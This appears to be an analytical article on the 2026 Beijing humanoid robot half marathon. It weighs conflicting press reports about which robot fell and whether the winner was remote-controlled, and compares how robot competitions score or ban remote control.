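The August report in Beijing Daily described the Guinness record for the most autonomous humanoids in a half marathon as "成功申报". Du (2026), in *北京亦庄人形机器人半马明年4月18日举办 全球招募正式启动*, used the same phrase a day earlier, so both reports probably drew on the same press material.

The phrase translates as "successfully applied for", which a reader would normally take to mean that Guinness had granted the record. But the verb 申报 means to submit a claim to an authority, so the phrase could strictly mean only that the organisers had submitted the application. Neither report gives the number of robots, the date of the award or any comment from Guinness. The Beijing Municipal Government's English notice about the 2027 race credits Beijing Daily and repeats the winning time, but doesn't mention the record. It may have been left out only for brevity, but the record remains unconfirmed.

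It is also unclear what Guinness would have counted. The title refers to robots taking part (参与), which suggests starters, of which there were about 39 going by the official share. If the rules required each robot to complete the course, at most 18 could have counted, and fewer if the rules also excluded teams that had switched to a backup. Even the lower number would probably have been enough for a first record, because hardly any robots navigated autonomously in 2025.

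## Whether the winner was remote-controlled and which robot crashed

Semafor's *China’s robot half marathon shows off humanoid advances* (2026) reports that the winner finished in under 51 minutes, but that it crashed, needed people to help it up and was "telecontrolled, rather than being fully autonomous". Semafor, an American news site, gave no source for this. If the winner was remote-controlled, the official result is wrong, because the organisers gave the title to a robot they said had steered itself.

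A robot may need help after a fall whether or not a person is steering it, and the evidence about the steering is much stronger than the evidence about the fall.

### Who steered the champion

The official sources agree on the champion's category. Hu and colleagues, whose report combined material from People's Daily and Beijing Daily, listed the Monkey King team's time of 50:26 as autonomous and the Jueying Chitu team's time of 48:19 as remote-controlled. Xinhua's photographers used the same categories in their captions for the Jueying Chitu robot at the start and finish and the Monkey King robot on the road and at the award ceremony.

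These are hardly independent observations. The photographers presumably took the categories from the organisers' entry list. The Associated Press report published by PBS also says that the winner navigated autonomously, but it attributes that to Global Times and the winning time to a WeChat post by the E-Town authorities. The agreement therefore doesn't show that anyone else checked what the organisers announced.

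The scoring provides a better argument. If the robot that ran 50:26 had been under remote control, its adjusted time would have been

3,026 × 1.2 ≈ 3,631 seconds, or 1:00:31.

If the champion had been scored as remote-controlled, its time of 50:26 would have ranked behind the remote-controlled Jueying Chitu robot's 48:19, because both would have had the same coefficient. The official result therefore makes sense only if the organisers scored the champion as autonomous.

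This evidence shows which category the champion competed in, but it can't rule out secret steering that the published checks might have missed. Semafor, however, described the winner as openly remote-controlled and didn't allege cheating. The openly remote-controlled robot at the front of the race belonged to the Jueying Chitu team.

Semafor most likely mixed up the first robot to finish with the official champion. In most races they would be the same. Semafor's description of the steering fits the first finisher, but "under 51 minutes" fits the champion's time of 50:26 better than the first finisher's 48:19.

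Some official coverage made this mistake easy to make. CGTN (2026), the English-language state broadcaster, opened its report with a model that finished in about 48 minutes "under controlled conditions", which may be a mistranslation of "under remote control". Its photograph showed Lightning crossing the line first. CGTN mentioned the champion only later, as "another robot from Honor's autonomous navigation team".

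### One name for several robots

Lightning is a robot model, and at least five teams ran one. They include the three medallists, the Jueying Chitu team and Pofeng Shandian, whose remote-controlled Lightning appears in a Xinhua photograph.

"Flash" and "Shandian" both come from the model's Chinese name, 闪电, which means "lightning", but some reporters took Shandian and Lightning for different machines. Jones, writing for the German broadcaster DW, called the champion Shandian and the remote-controlled robot Lightning. The Hong Kong broadcaster TVB did the same on the evening of the race in *2026 Beijing robot half-marathon drew over 100 teams and 300 robots* (2026).

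| Source | Monkey King robot (autonomous, 50:26) | Jueying Chitu robot (remote control, 48:19) |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 闪电 | 闪电 |
| Xinhua | Flash | Flash |
| Jones | Shandian | Lightning |
| TVB | Shandian | Lightning |

The split probably came from combining two English sources. The Beijing Municipal Government used "Shandian" for the champion, while Global Times used "Lightning" for the robot that crossed the line first. An editor using both would have had a separate name for each robot and no reason to suspect that the names were the same word.

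Team names add to the confusion. The runner-up team was Leiting Shandian, so "Shandian" could mean the model, the silver medallist's team or the remote-controlled Pofeng Shandian. In a photograph caption, Tao and colleagues call the first finisher the "Robotics D1", although D1 was also the name of the wheeled pacemaker.

Jones and TVB at least use names that distinguish the two robots. A report that says only that "Lightning" fell is a greater problem, because the name could mean any of five machines.

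### Which robot fell

The earliest reports identify the winner as the robot that fell. *Honor robots claim top 3 spots at Beijing half marathon* (Yang, 2026), published by China Daily at 10:23 on race morning, reports that the winning Lightning hit a barricade in the final sprint, fell, and finished after "adjustments by staff". *Honor robot takes top honours in Beijing half marathon* (2026), a Reuters story that RTHK published at 10:38, describes the 50:26 winner crashing into the railing and needing help just metres from the line.

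Yang seems to have given the champion's time but described the first finisher's race, in which case the first finisher was probably also the robot that fell. She wrote that the winner led from start to finish. That describes the Jueying Chitu robot, which started first and crossed the line first. The Monkey King robot started and finished later, so it almost certainly never led on the road. It may have led on adjusted time, but a spectator or television viewer couldn't have seen that.

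Several other outlets say the champion fell, but their reports are weaker evidence than their number suggests. New Atlas' *Robot smashes human record in half-marathon* (2026), citing China Daily, repeats that the winner led throughout and then fell. It also illustrates the 50:26 victory with a CGTN clip captioned "48:19", so it evidently treated the two robots as one. Smithsonian magazine relied on the New York Times for the fall, and Scientific American and The Next Web gave no source.

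Smithsonian and The Next Web are harder to dismiss than New Atlas, because both knew that a second, remote-controlled Lightning had finished in 48:19 and still wrote that the champion fell. But neither explained how it could tell which robot fell. The Next Web was careless about Lightning's running speed, giving it as 4 metres per second. A half marathon at that speed takes 88 minutes.

The most specific account, however, indicates that the robot that crashed was not the winner. At 12:37 on race day, TVB's *Robots run in half marathon in Beijing* (2026) reported that a Lightning hit the divider beside the track about 50 metres from the finish, fell, got up with help from staff and crossed the line in 48:19. TVB's evening report added that this robot was remote-controlled, that the scoring adjusted its time to 57 minutes, and that a different Honor robot won in 50:26. These details fit only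 the Jueying Chitu robot.

TVB also made mistakes. At midday it reported that the human world record was over an hour, and in the evening it reported that the robots averaged 28 km/h, which would mean finishing in about 45 minutes. TVB mentioned only one Lightning at midday, so it may have assumed early on that the robot in the crash footage was the first finisher and never checked. Its two reports are therefore best treated as one piece of evidence.

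BroBible (2026), an American entertainment site, and the Chinese outlet Baobian also wrote that the remote-controlled robot was the one that fell. BroBible is a weak source. It calculated that 50:26 was nearly one minute faster than 57:20, when the difference is almost seven minutes. It also embedded a video of the crash from a social media post by Kyle Chan without mentioning that Chan contradicted its account by identifying the robot as the one that finished in 50:26.

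The Associated Press and Jones both reported that a robot bumped into a barrier, but did not say which robot. Hu and colleagues gave the results for both Lightnings but did not mention a fall. Yang and Li's China Daily article the next day left out both the fall and the claim that the champion had led throughout. Perhaps Yang had realised the mistake, or perhaps the state newspaper preferred to report a win without a fall.

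### Could two Lightnings have fallen?

Tencent Technology, another Chinese outlet, reported that the champion fell about 200 metres from the finish. TVB reported that the remote-controlled robot fell 50 metres from the finish. If both distances are accurate, there were two falls, and both sets of reports could be right.

The difference in distance is weak evidence of two separate falls. At 7 metres per second, a robot covers the 150 metres between the two points in about 21 seconds, and distances are hard to judge from television pictures taken from far away. BroBible put the fall only "a few feet" from the tape, but that is no reason to infer a third fall. More importantly, none of these accounts describes two Lightnings falling. If two nearly identical robots from one company had both hit a barrier within sight of the finish, somebody would probably have reported it, because it would have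 been a better story than a single crash.

Robots fell fairly often elsewhere on the course. Xinhua photographed a fall by an autonomous Tiangong 1.0 Ultra. None of its photo captions describes a Lightning on the ground, but photographers could easily have missed a fall that lasted a few seconds.

### What would identify the robot

Video could settle the question if it showed a clock. The robots started 30 seconds apart and the Jueying Chitu robot went first, so the Monkey King robot started at least 30 seconds later. It also took 2 minutes and 7 seconds longer to run the course. It must therefore have crossed the line at least

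0:30 + 2:07 = 2:37

after the Jueying Chitu robot. In an uncut recording of the finish, the robot that fell was the Jueying Chitu team's if it was the first to arrive. BroBible linked to a video of the whole race, but none of the outlets that disagree about the fall reported making this check. Short clips cut this evidence out, which may be why the wrong label could spread so easily.

A race number could also show whether the fallen robot was the champion. A social media post that BroBible reproduced calls the champion "Robot No. 9", but the post came from an account promoting Honor's suppliers to investors, and no other source confirms the number. If it is correct, a 9 visible on the fallen robot would identify it as the champion. The Xinmin Evening News reported the number 42 for Banxing's robot, which suggests that numbers followed the qualifying order. If they did and the champion was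 No. 9, it started ninth, four minutes after the Jueying Chitu robot, and finished about six minutes after it.

Colour is less useful for identifying the robots, because several Lightnings may have been red and the photo captions don't name a team. Scientific American published a photograph of a red Lightning, captioned as the fastest robot. This could be the Jueying Chitu team's robot, which was the fastest on the road, and Chitu (赤兔) means "red hare", after a famous warhorse. But Smithsonian published a photograph of a red and black Lightning by the same photographer and captioned it as the 50:26 winner.

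The live broadcast gives another reason to suspect the Jueying Chitu robot. At about 7:50, while Banxing's engineers were waiting at the start, the big screen showed the first starter approaching 10 km. The broadcast was evidently following that robot, so viewers would probably have seen it fall. A reporter who saw the leading robot crash and later heard that an Honor robot had won in 50:26 could easily have taken them for the same machine. The opposite mistake, attributing the champion's fall to the robot that finished several minutes earlier, seems less likely.

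The robot that fell was probably the Jueying Chitu team's, but the evidence is not conclusive. Reuters had a photographer at the finish, and its account and the one Smithsonian took from the New York Times may be based on observations that neither outlet explained. A judge followed each robot and should have recorded any fall, but the organisers have not published those records.

### What the fall could have changed

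Being lifted did not change a robot's category, so the Monkey King robot would still have been an autonomous entry if it was the one that fell. Any help the staff gave with its heading would have affected only the last 50 metres, or 0.2% of the course (0.9% using Tencent Technology's figure of 200 metres).

The Next Web, by contrast, overstated Lightning's capabilities. It listed recovery from the collision among them, but also reported that staff had to help the robot up.

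The fall delayed the robot, but nobody has published how long it was on the ground. If it was the Jueying Chitu robot, the finishing times suggest that it almost certainly would not have won without the fall. It would have had to lose 6 minutes and 17 seconds on the ground for the fall to account for its gap to the champion after weighting, and even third place was more than four minutes away.

The champion had a much smaller margin, finishing in 50:26, only 30 seconds ahead of the Leiting Shandian team's 50:56. If the champion was the robot that fell, it would have lost the race had its rescue taken 31 seconds longer.

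## How other robot competitions score remote control

The World Humanoid Robot Games, another large humanoid competition in Beijing, began in August 2025. To favour autonomy, its organisers have multiplied finishing times (as the half marathon did), given remote-controlled robots lower scores in practical tasks, and barred remote control from some events.

### Multiplying a time

The rules of the first World Humanoid Robot Games multiplied an autonomous robot's time by 0.8 in five races and counted a remote-controlled robot's time in full. The official rulebook, 世界人形机器人运动会组委会's *2025世界人形机器人运动会比赛规则* (2025), applies this coefficient to the 100, 400 and 1,500 metres, the 4×100-metre relay and a 100-metre obstacle race. The organising committee was still adjusting the rules when it published them in July, but The Robot Report's account of the event also mentions the coefficient.

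Autonomous robots had a slightly larger advantage than in the E-Town half marathon. They could take up to 25% longer than remote-controlled robots and still beat them (1 / 0.8 = 1.25), compared with 20% in E-Town.

The coefficient decided the 100 metres. All About Industries reports that the autonomous Tiangong Ultra won gold although a remote-controlled robot ran faster. Tiangong Ultra's time was 21.50 seconds, according to Global Times' *Games close, China's humanoid robots race on* (2026). If that is the time it actually ran, it counted as

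21.50 × 0.8 = 17.20 seconds,

and the faster robot must have taken between 17.20 and 21.50 seconds.

A coefficient below 1 can make the winner's official time faster than the time it actually ran. The official time of 17.20 seconds was more than four seconds faster than the robot's actual time, so comparing it with a human sprinter's time would be misleading. The half marathon avoided this by adding time to the remote-controlled robots' results, so the champion's adjusted time was also its actual time.

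A bigger problem is that the same 0.8 coefficient applied to very different navigation tasks. In the 100 metres, a robot ran straight ahead in a lane 1.22 metres wide, with an empty lane on each side. In the obstacle race, it had to weave between posts, climb a spiral staircase and cross a beam 50 cm wide. The discount may be generous for following a straight lane but far too small for recognising a staircase. The committee used no coefficient in the standing jumps, presumably because they require little steering.

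The 2025 rulebook was clearer about cases that mix autonomy and remote control than the published accounts of the half marathon. It counted semi-automatic control as remote control, so a robot whose operator set only its speed would not have qualified as autonomous. Teams on the track had to choose a control method before the race and could not change it afterwards. An operator could give an autonomous robot only the command to start.

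The rules also treated lifting a fallen robot separately from steering it. An operator needed a referee's permission to lift the robot, and the clock kept running. The team received a 30-second penalty only if the rescue got in another robot's way. As in E-Town, a team lost time when its robot fell, but the robot stayed in the same category.

### Reducing a score

The first Games also had six practical events, such as moving boxes in a mock factory and picking medicines from shelves. These produced points instead of times, and autonomous teams had theirs multiplied by 1.5. In the box-moving event, for example, the formula was

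score = (task points + time points) × coefficient − deductions.

In the first round, each of two boxes was worth 20 task points, and the team that moved both fastest received 10 time points. A remote-controlled robot could therefore score at most 40 + 10 = 50. With the 1.5 multiplier for autonomy, a robot that moved both boxes too slowly to earn time points still scored 40 × 1.5 = 60. A team whose robot could finish the task by itself didn't need to hurry to beat remote-controlled rivals. That encourages slow, careful work, which may be what a factory wants from a new machine.

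A team whose software was likely to fail halfway, however, had good reason to use remote control, much as in the half marathon. An autonomous robot that moved only one of the two boxes scored 30, less than a remote-controlled robot that moved both, and its team could not advance to the next round.

In another factory event, robots had 15 minutes to put engine valves into a tray, at 20 points each. After weighting, a remote-controlled robot that placed three valves and an autonomous robot that placed two both scored 60. The committee broke ties by task points before weighting, so the remote-controlled robot won. With this coefficient, an autonomous robot needed more than two-thirds of a remote-controlled rival's task points to beat it.

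In 2026 the organisers widened the scoring gap between autonomous and remote-controlled robots. *第二届世界人形机器人运动会将举行51个项目1301场比赛* (2026), a summary of the new rules by the state broadcaster's news service, 央视新闻, gives a coefficient of 1 for autonomous robots and 0.5 for remote-controlled ones in the practical events. In the valve example, the autonomous robot would score 40 and the remote-controlled one 30. An autonomous robot now needs to do only a little more than half as much as a remote-controlled one to outscore it.

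A large advantage for autonomy also gives teams more reason to help an "autonomous" robot unofficially. In the 2025 box-moving event, a robot lost only two points for each extra command after the start. The slow autonomous robot with 60 points could have received four such commands and still finished on 52, ahead of the best possible remote-controlled score. This small deduction is hard to reconcile with the rulebook's own definition of autonomy, which allows no commands after the start.

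In the half marathon, a team may have had reason to let its robot crash rather than take over the controls and lose its place in the autonomous category. A penalty of, say, one minute for each intervention would remove that incentive. But officials would need to know when an operator had sent a command, which is easier beside a five-metre square than along 21 km of road.

The committee also hindered remote control more directly, by placing operators in the 2025 practical events behind opaque walls two metres high. The operators presumably had to rely on the robot's cameras, which is closer to real remote work than steering a robot from a few metres away.

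### Barring remote control

Gymnastics and dance were already open only to autonomous robots in 2025. That rule prevents anyone from steering the robot, but it is a weak test of autonomy because a robot can perform a stored routine without perceiving much of its surroundings or making many decisions.

The organisers extended the ban to running in 2026. On 2 June, the Beijing Municipal Government's *2nd World Humanoid Robot Games to Run in Beijing in August!* (2026) announced that only fully autonomous robots could enter the 100 metres. According to Xinhua, officials added the 400 metres, 1,500 metres and relay ten days later, citing rapid progress in autonomous running. By August the ban covered every competitive event except the 100-metre and 400-metre obstacle races, according to 央视新闻. The Beijing Municipal Government's *2nd World Humanoid Robot Games* (2026) confirms this in English, but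 calls the obstacle races "hurdle races" and omits the 0.5 coefficient for practical tasks.

These are official summaries, not the 2026 rulebook. The state broadcaster's account should be reliable on the main points because its parent organisation co-hosted the Games, but it may leave out exceptions. For example, some press coverage says remote control was also allowed in kickboxing.

Running times fell sharply under the ban on remote control. Tiangong Ultra won the 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, and the winning time in the 1,500 metres fell from 6:34.40 to 2:21.64. The ban explains little of this improvement. Beijing Review's *Autonomous athletes* (2026) reports that Tiangong Ultra also had better joints and a lighter frame. Cui Jie, a referee, told Global Times that more robots were competing autonomously than a year earlier, especially in running. This was to be expected, because robots had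 to be autonomous to enter. The results show that autonomous robots can be very fast on a track.

A ban may also encourage teams to build navigation for one venue. Tiangong Ultra's developers replaced lane-following with positioning on a map so that the robot could sprint without relying on the painted lines. This is a sensible way to win on an oval track, and it may work in other places that a team can map in advance, but it won't help much in a place the robot has never seen.

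The relay shows what can happen when remote control is banned before most teams are ready. Only Team Tiangong completed the race and reached the final, which it won in 4:11.44. A single Tiangong robot ran 400 metres in 38.15 seconds, less than a sixth of that time. A team member said the baton exchange was one of the biggest challenges, because large robots following preset paths at speed could easily collide on a track 2.1 metres wide. Remote-controlled teams might also have struggled with this, so the one-team final does not prove that the ban kept other teams from finishing.

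In the obstacle races, by contrast, the organisers allowed remote control and dropped the coefficient. 陈 (2026) reported in *第二届世界人形机器人运动会50个赛项确定* that the organisers wanted to focus on whether robots could get through difficult terrain reliably. An adjustment would interfere with that, since a robot with excellent balance could lose to one with better cameras.

PNDbotics' robot Adam mostly walked the 2025 obstacle race without sensing what lay ahead. For 2026, the team planned to have an operator switch the robot to a different locomotion model for each obstacle. Team leader Dai Boyang told Beijing Daily that he hoped Adam would eventually recognise the obstacles and choose the model itself. Without a coefficient, the scoring did not reward teams for attempting this in 2026. The team had also found that lighting and reflections in the arena interfered with the robot's depth vision, so a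 ban on remote control might have made the race mainly a test of the robots' cameras rather than their climbing.

A competition can also ban remote control for only part of a task. GSMA's *MWC 上海 人形机器人点球大赛赛事说明*, the rules for a robot penalty shoot-out at a mobile-industry trade fair in Shanghai, requires robots to make their own decisions when shooting but lets people control the goalkeepers. Shooting is easier to do autonomously because the ball is stationary, whereas a goalkeeper has to react to a moving one.

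Separate categories avoid the need to compare the two kinds of control. The Robot Warrior Challenge, a disaster-rescue competition that Beijing scheduled for October 2026, had six categories, one for each combination of two control methods and three robot types. But *Beijing to host robotics competition in October* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) reports only 24 registered teams in September, an average of four per category, so winning a category would not mean very much.

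### The April race under other rules

The table applies these methods to the two fastest Lightning robots in the April half marathon. The fourth row multiplies a remote-controlled robot's average speed by 0.5, the factor used in the 2026 practical tasks, which doubles the robot's time.

| Rule | Monkey King (autonomous) | Jueying Chitu (remote control) | Champion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 50:26 | 48:19 | Jueying Chitu |
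| Remote-controlled time × 1.2 (the actual rule) | 50:26 | 57:59 | Monkey King |
| Autonomous time × 0.8 | 40:21 | 48:19 | Monkey King |
| Remote-controlled speed × 0.5 | 50:26 | 1:36:38 | Monkey King |
| Remote control barred | 50:26 | no result | Monkey King |
| Separate categories | 50:26 | 48:19 | one in each category |

The same robot wins under every rule that favours autonomy, but the rules affect the rest of the field differently. Halving the speeds of remote-controlled robots would have put the autonomous Tiangong Ultra that finished in 1 hour and 15 minutes ahead of the Jueying Chitu team's robot, which was almost 27 minutes faster. That penalty seems excessive for a race that is also meant to test legs, motors and batteries. A ban on remote control would have removed 29 of the 47 finishers and left the same three robots on the podium.

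These comparisons assume that the teams would have made the same choices under different rules, which is unlikely. With no adjustment, the Monkey King team might also have used remote control, and could have beaten 48:19. Under a ban, the Jueying Chitu team might have entered an autonomous robot. Some of the other remote-controlled teams would have done the same and some would not have entered, so the number of finishers could have differed from 18.

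Banning remote control would probably have been premature in April, when about 60% of the teams relied on it. The coefficient let those teams race and still gave the title to an autonomous robot. Separate categories would have been a reasonable alternative, since 18 and 29 finishers were enough for a proper contest in each. But without a single ranking, the fastest remote-controlled teams would not have faced the same direct pressure to switch to autonomy.

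### The 2027 half marathon

The next race is due on 18 April 2027. The organisers opened pre-registration in August 2026 and asked teams to apply by email. They said they would post details of the rules and prizes later on the event's WeChat account, according to the Beijing Municipal Government.

By early December 2026, the organisers did not appear to have published new rules on the control categories, the coefficient or human help. Beijing Daily reported a promise of a larger event with a better race format but gave no details. 华侨网's *2027北京亦庄人形机器人半马启动全球招募* (2026) says the organisers plan stricter competition standards and larger rewards. "Stricter" could mean a higher coefficient, a ban on remote control, heavier penalties for backup robots or just a shorter time limit.

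The organisers presented the main rules for the April 2026 race at a press conference on 25 December 2025, as Yang reported, less than four months before the start. If they follow a similar schedule, they may announce the 2027 rules soon, in late December.

The Games may be a precedent, since within a year they replaced a coefficient for remote control with a ban in running events. Beijing officials promote the two competitions as a pair. Liang Hongjun, an official at the city's economy and information technology bureau, told the Beijing News that each year's half-marathon champion would take the athletes' oath at the Games in August. This link is only weak evidence that the half marathon will copy the Games' rules.

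A ban could conflict with the organisers' wish for a larger race, because the roughly 63 teams that used remote control in April would have to develop navigation software or drop out. However, the Games grew from 280 teams to 666 in the year they restricted remote control. Many of those teams entered other kinds of events, though, and a team that can make a robot run 100 metres by itself may still be far from ready for 21 km of road.
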